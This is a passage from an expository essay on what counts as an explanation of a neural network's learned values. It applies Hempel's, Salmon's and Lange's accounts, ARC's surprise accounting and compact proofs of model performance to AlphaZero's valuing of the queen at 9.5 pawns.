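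True premises can support opposite conclusions. In Hempel's example, 90% of people infected with the malaria parasite fall ill, but 95% of people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do not. If Jones is infected and has the gene, the first figure would explain an illness and the second would explain good health. Hempel therefore required the probability to stay the same in every narrower group the case is known to belong to. Among infected people with the gene, 95% stay well, so only the gene can explain what happens to Jones. Under the same rule, the 95% figure for queens in chess could not explain a win in a locked position, where queens are known to do worse.

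Hempel also required the statistical premise to be a law, which must describe a kind of event that could be repeated indefinitely, not a list of individual cases. A claim about what AlphaZero does whenever it has an extra queen could qualify. "The side with the extra queen won 95% of these 1,000 games" does not, because it only reports evidence for such a law.

By Hempel's standard, the training procedure and the games easily explain why the network stores 9.5, because the number follows from them. To explain why 9.5 fits the games, someone would have to deduce that fit from more general laws, such as the rules of chess and a description of the players, which nobody has done. Hempel's model still allows the unexplained regularity to be a premise in explaining other things.

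### Whether a factor makes a difference

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, objected that an argument can meet Hempel's conditions without explaining anything. Almost everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers within a week, but so does almost everyone who doesn't. Arguments from strict laws have the same problem. Table salt under a dissolving spell always dissolves in water, but the spell does not explain why.

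Salmon proposed that a factor C helps to explain a result B, within a class of cases A, only if it changes the probability:

P(B given A and C) ≠ P(B given A).

A full explanation sorts the cases into groups until no further division would change the probabilities. Suppose players with an extra queen win 90% of their games overall, made up of 95% in open positions, which are nine tenths of the total, and 45% in locked ones. The variance between the groups is

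0.9 × (0.95 − 0.90)² + 0.1 × (0.45 − 0.90)² = 0.0225.

Salmon multiplies the variance by 4 so that the measure runs from 0 to 1. Here the result is 0.09, and sorting the positions into open and locked removes this variation.

Unlike Hempel, Salmon does not require the final probability to be high. Salmon later endorsed the philosopher Alberto Coffa's contrast between Hempel's probabilities, which concern what someone should expect, and his own, which are objective frequencies.

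A factor can also change the probability of a result without being the reason for it. A storm is more likely when a barometer falls, but once we know that air pressure has dropped over the whole area, the barometer reading doesn't change the probability any further. Salmon says that the drop in pressure "screens off" the barometer from the storm.

Salmon was writing about single events, but the same test can be applied to the stored weight. It gives different answers to the two questions:

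- **Why the network stores 9.5.** Once we know the training procedure and every training game, the way a queen moves makes no further difference to the weight. The games screen off the rules, so the explanation can stop at the data.
- **Why 9.5 fits new games.** Once we know the rules and the players' programs, the training games make no further difference to who wins. Like the barometer, they are useful for prediction but are not the reason for the result.

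Experiments with altered rules showed that the rules affect the queen's value. But Salmon's standard requires only the relevant factors and the probabilities that go with them, all of which could be measured. By that standard, a large enough table of results under different rules and players would explain why 9.5 fits, even if nobody could derive any of its entries.

Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, argues, against Hempel and Salmon, that a probability below 1 never explains why an outcome, or a collection of outcomes, occurred. If so, a 95% win probability explains neither a particular win nor a total of 950 wins in 1,000 games. This leaves open whether the probability itself has an explanation.

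### Luck and coincidence

Some facts about groups can seemingly be explained without mentioning causes. Suppose 100 equally strong networks each play 100 games, with no draws. The top scorer will typically win about 62 or 63 games through luck. It will win about 50 of its next 100 on average, although nothing has made it weaker. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean.

Lange (2022), in *In Defense of Really Statistical Explanations*, argues that really statistical explanations are genuine explanations and do not work by describing causes. They apply only to facts about collections. Roski had argued that every supposed example is either a causal explanation or not an explanation. Lange replies that a causal reading misses the insight the statistics provide.

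Lange has also argued that the causal histories of all the cases could in principle explain the same facts. Here, that would mean the history of every game. Witteveen (2019), in *Regression explanation and statistical autonomy*, disagrees and thinks Lange has misunderstood how statistical explanations are independent of causes.

A really statistical explanation could show why two large samples of AlphaZero's games give nearly the same queen value, since luck mostly averages out in both. It could not show why the value is 9.5, because luck would average out whatever the value was.

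Another of Lange's ideas concerns agreement between values. Lange (2010) argues in *What Are Mathematical Coincidences?* that mathematical facts can all follow from the same starting point and still form a coincidence if no single explanation covers them together.

The equal mobility of the archbishop and the rook on an empty chessboard provides a possible example. On a board with n squares on each side, a rook averages 2(n − 1) moves, and an archbishop averages

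2(n − 1)(2n − 1)/(3n) + 8(n − 1)(n − 2)/n².

For boards larger than a single square, setting the two averages equal and simplifying gives

n² − 11n + 24 = (n − 3)(n − 8) = 0.

The averages therefore agree only when n is 3 or 8. This proof is complete and short enough to satisfy ARC's no-coincidence principle. By Lange's standard, though, the agreement is probably still a coincidence, because each average comes from a separate count of moves and the two formulas happen to give the same value when n is 8.

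The queen is worth 9.5 pawns in AlphaZero's games and 9.6 in Pav's sample of human games. The shared rules of chess alone do not explain why such different players produce such similar values. By Lange's standard, a derivation of AlphaZero's value would leave that agreement unexplained unless the same reasoning also covered the human games.

### Counting surprise in bits

None of these philosophers gives a single number for how much an explanation leaves out. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes one:

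total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

Both terms are in bits, where an event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. The first term counts the details of the explanation that could have been different and just happened to work out. The second measures how unlikely the result would still be, given the explanation, if everything else were left to chance.

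ARC's example is a circuit that takes eight yes-or-no inputs. The inputs go to two halves of the circuit, each with seven AND or OR gates, and there are NOT gates at various points. A last gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but its output is TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. ARC explains this in stages:

1. With no explanation, each output could equally well have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.
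2. The last gate is an OR gate, which gives TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Noting this costs 1 bit and leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits.
3. The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern. There are 15 pairs of matching places, and in each pair the pattern determines whether the two places are the same or different, which costs 15 bits. If the other gates were random, the halves would now tend slightly to disagree, and the chance of TRUE would rise to 0.78125.
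4. Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. This costs another 7 bits and makes one half the exact opposite of the other. One of them is therefore always TRUE, and so is the output.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
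| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

A step that seems to achieve almost nothing can still be necessary. The pattern of NOT gates saves less than a tenth of a bit by itself, but the final explanation depends on it.

The same method applies to chess. Suppose one side has an extra queen in each of 1,000 games, with the invented winning rates used above and no draws. Stating a rate measured from n games takes about ½·log₂n bits, as with Black's wins in Go. Suppose also that defining a locked position takes 10 bits.

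| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One measured rate, 90% | 5 | 469 | 474 |
| Two measured rates, 95% and 45% | 18 | 357 | 375 |
| The same two rates, derived from the rules and the players | 10 + the derivation | 357 | 367 + the derivation |

Copying the two rates from the data takes about 8 bits, so a derivation with more than 8 bits of arbitrary choices would be a worse explanation of these games than the copied rates. Copying the queen's value to the nearest half pawn, from a range of 16 pawns, takes 5 bits. Betza's "Magic Number", 0.68275, takes about 17 bits if all five decimal places count, which is more than it takes to copy the rook value that Betza chose it to match.

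Deriving values is worthwhile when one derivation covers many of them. Tomašev and colleagues estimated four piece values, relative to the pawn, for each of ten sets of rules. At 5 bits each, copying all 40 takes 200 bits. A derivation with 50 bits of arbitrary choices would take 150 fewer and would also apply to rules that nobody has tried.

ARC also suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that went into producing the result. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Training selected 9.5 from many possible values, and that selection can account for the 5 bits needed to copy it. By this test, the copied number can adequately explain why the network stores 9.5. Why the games favour 9.5 is a separate question, because training did not select the rules that made queens so useful.

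### Proofs that a network works

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps prove something about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers then looked for short proofs that each network's accuracy was above some level.

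Each network has a single attention head, which gives about 3.4 times as much attention to any number as to the number just below it. The network then copies what it attends to. Anyone who knows this does not need to check all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs.

One proof considers only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The network must be right on a longer list if it is right on every such input made from that list's numbers with the same largest and last number. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and assume the worst case for whatever it leaves out.

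| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column shows how many numbers it would still take to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation is right. With no explanation, it would take 2³⁰ numbers, one score for each of the 64 possible answers to each of the 64⁴ inputs.

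The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third is 16 times shorter than the second, but its guarantee is 25 points lower. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

The main obstacle was noise. The explanation simplifies several tables of weights, and the real errors this causes are small, but a proof has to allow for all of them adding up in the worst way. When the researchers simplified each table separately, they had to allow for an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless.

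*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general test of explanations, regardless of how researchers found them. A program called a verifier takes a network's weights and an explanation, and returns a level of performance that the network is guaranteed to reach. A good explanation makes the guarantee higher or the proof shorter. The paper cites two later studies, from 2024 and 2025, that use the method.

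ARC funded the original study but considers proof too strict for large networks. Proving that no hidden pattern exists is often very hard. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random gives the right estimate. ARC therefore assumes no further structure until someone points it out. For the same small transformers, ARC's estimate follows much the same reasoning as the second proof, but it approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst. This brings it much closer to the networks' real accuracy than the guarantees are.

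This approach gives up certainty. Before 2022, nobody had pointed out that KataGo misjudges rings of stones, so an estimate that assumed no further structure could have missed the problem. A valid proof about every position would have revealed it, but would be far too long for anyone to write.

A compact proof takes a network's weights as given, so it need not explain why a queen is worth 9.5 pawns. It may not depend on the exact number either. Suppose a program counts only material and values a rook at 5.63 pawns. A proof that it prefers a queen to a rook, but two rooks to a queen, needs only the fact that the queen's value lies between 5.63 and 11.26.

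### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a standard that concerns the kind of explanation rather than its length. They call an explanation of a network mechanistic if it is

- **model-level**: it is about the network itself, not a larger system that uses the network;
- **ontic**: it refers to things that really exist in the network, not just to ideas that help people predict what it does;
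- **causal-mechanistic**: it follows the process from input to output without gaps;
- **falsifiable**: evidence could show that it is wrong.

The explanation must match the network's intermediate steps as well as its output. So if a network stores a fixed value for the queen, mobility cannot explain its scores, even if mobility predicts them fairly well.

This definition excludes several explanations from earlier sections. Stockfish's search is not part of its network, so an explanation that relies on the search is not model-level. The queen weight that McGrath and colleagues fitted to AlphaZero's output may not correspond to any part of AlphaZero. The 9.5 in the test case, however, is a number in the network, and a researcher can trace its effect from the board to the score. This trace is a complete mechanistic explanation of how the network uses the number, but like any account of a circuit,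 it does not explain why the number is 9.5.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that how detailed an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to adjust a network roughly can accept a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety. A chess coach could reasonably stop at 9.5, but a researcher who has to know whether that number will still work under new rules would need more detail.

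### Explanations that nobody can grasp

All the standards so far leave open whether a person has to understand the explanation. ARC would accept an explanation that is as long as the network itself. It hopes to find such explanations through automatic training that aims to minimize the total surprise.

There is a good argument for accepting explanations too long for a person to read. If a network relies on thousands of separate regularities, any explanation short enough to read must omit most of them, possibly including the cause of a rare failure. An algorithm can take them all into account. Under surprise accounting, a lookup table also counts as the explanation of memorised facts if no alternative has a lower total surprise, because a short explanation may not exist.

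Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view. They hold that an explanation answers a "why" question, and that people understand something when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. Compression alone is not enough. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the original data but doesn't help anyone understand the data better.

They also warn that as AI systems take over more intellectual work, people could end up living in a world built on knowledge that no human has. Their hope of avoiding this rests on a conjecture they call Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important about how systems like these behave, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory; its weak form is that people can understand most of it. They call ideas that people could never understand "alien concepts", and offer no argument that networks contain few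 of them.

The evidence from chess is mixed. The grandmasters whom Schut and colleagues taught seem to have learned some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas, but nobody understands the 262-move win yet.

An explanation nobody can grasp can still explain something, since an estimator of the kind ARC wants could predict the effects of new rules. But someone who saw only the estimator's output would understand the queen no better than before.

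The proofs by Gross and colleagues suggest a compromise. Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument, which people can read, that a certain calculation never overstates a network's accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one network, which only a computer needs to follow. An estimator for chess could have the same two parts, so that people would understand why they should trust its figure of 9.5 even if they could not follow how the queen's moves produce it.
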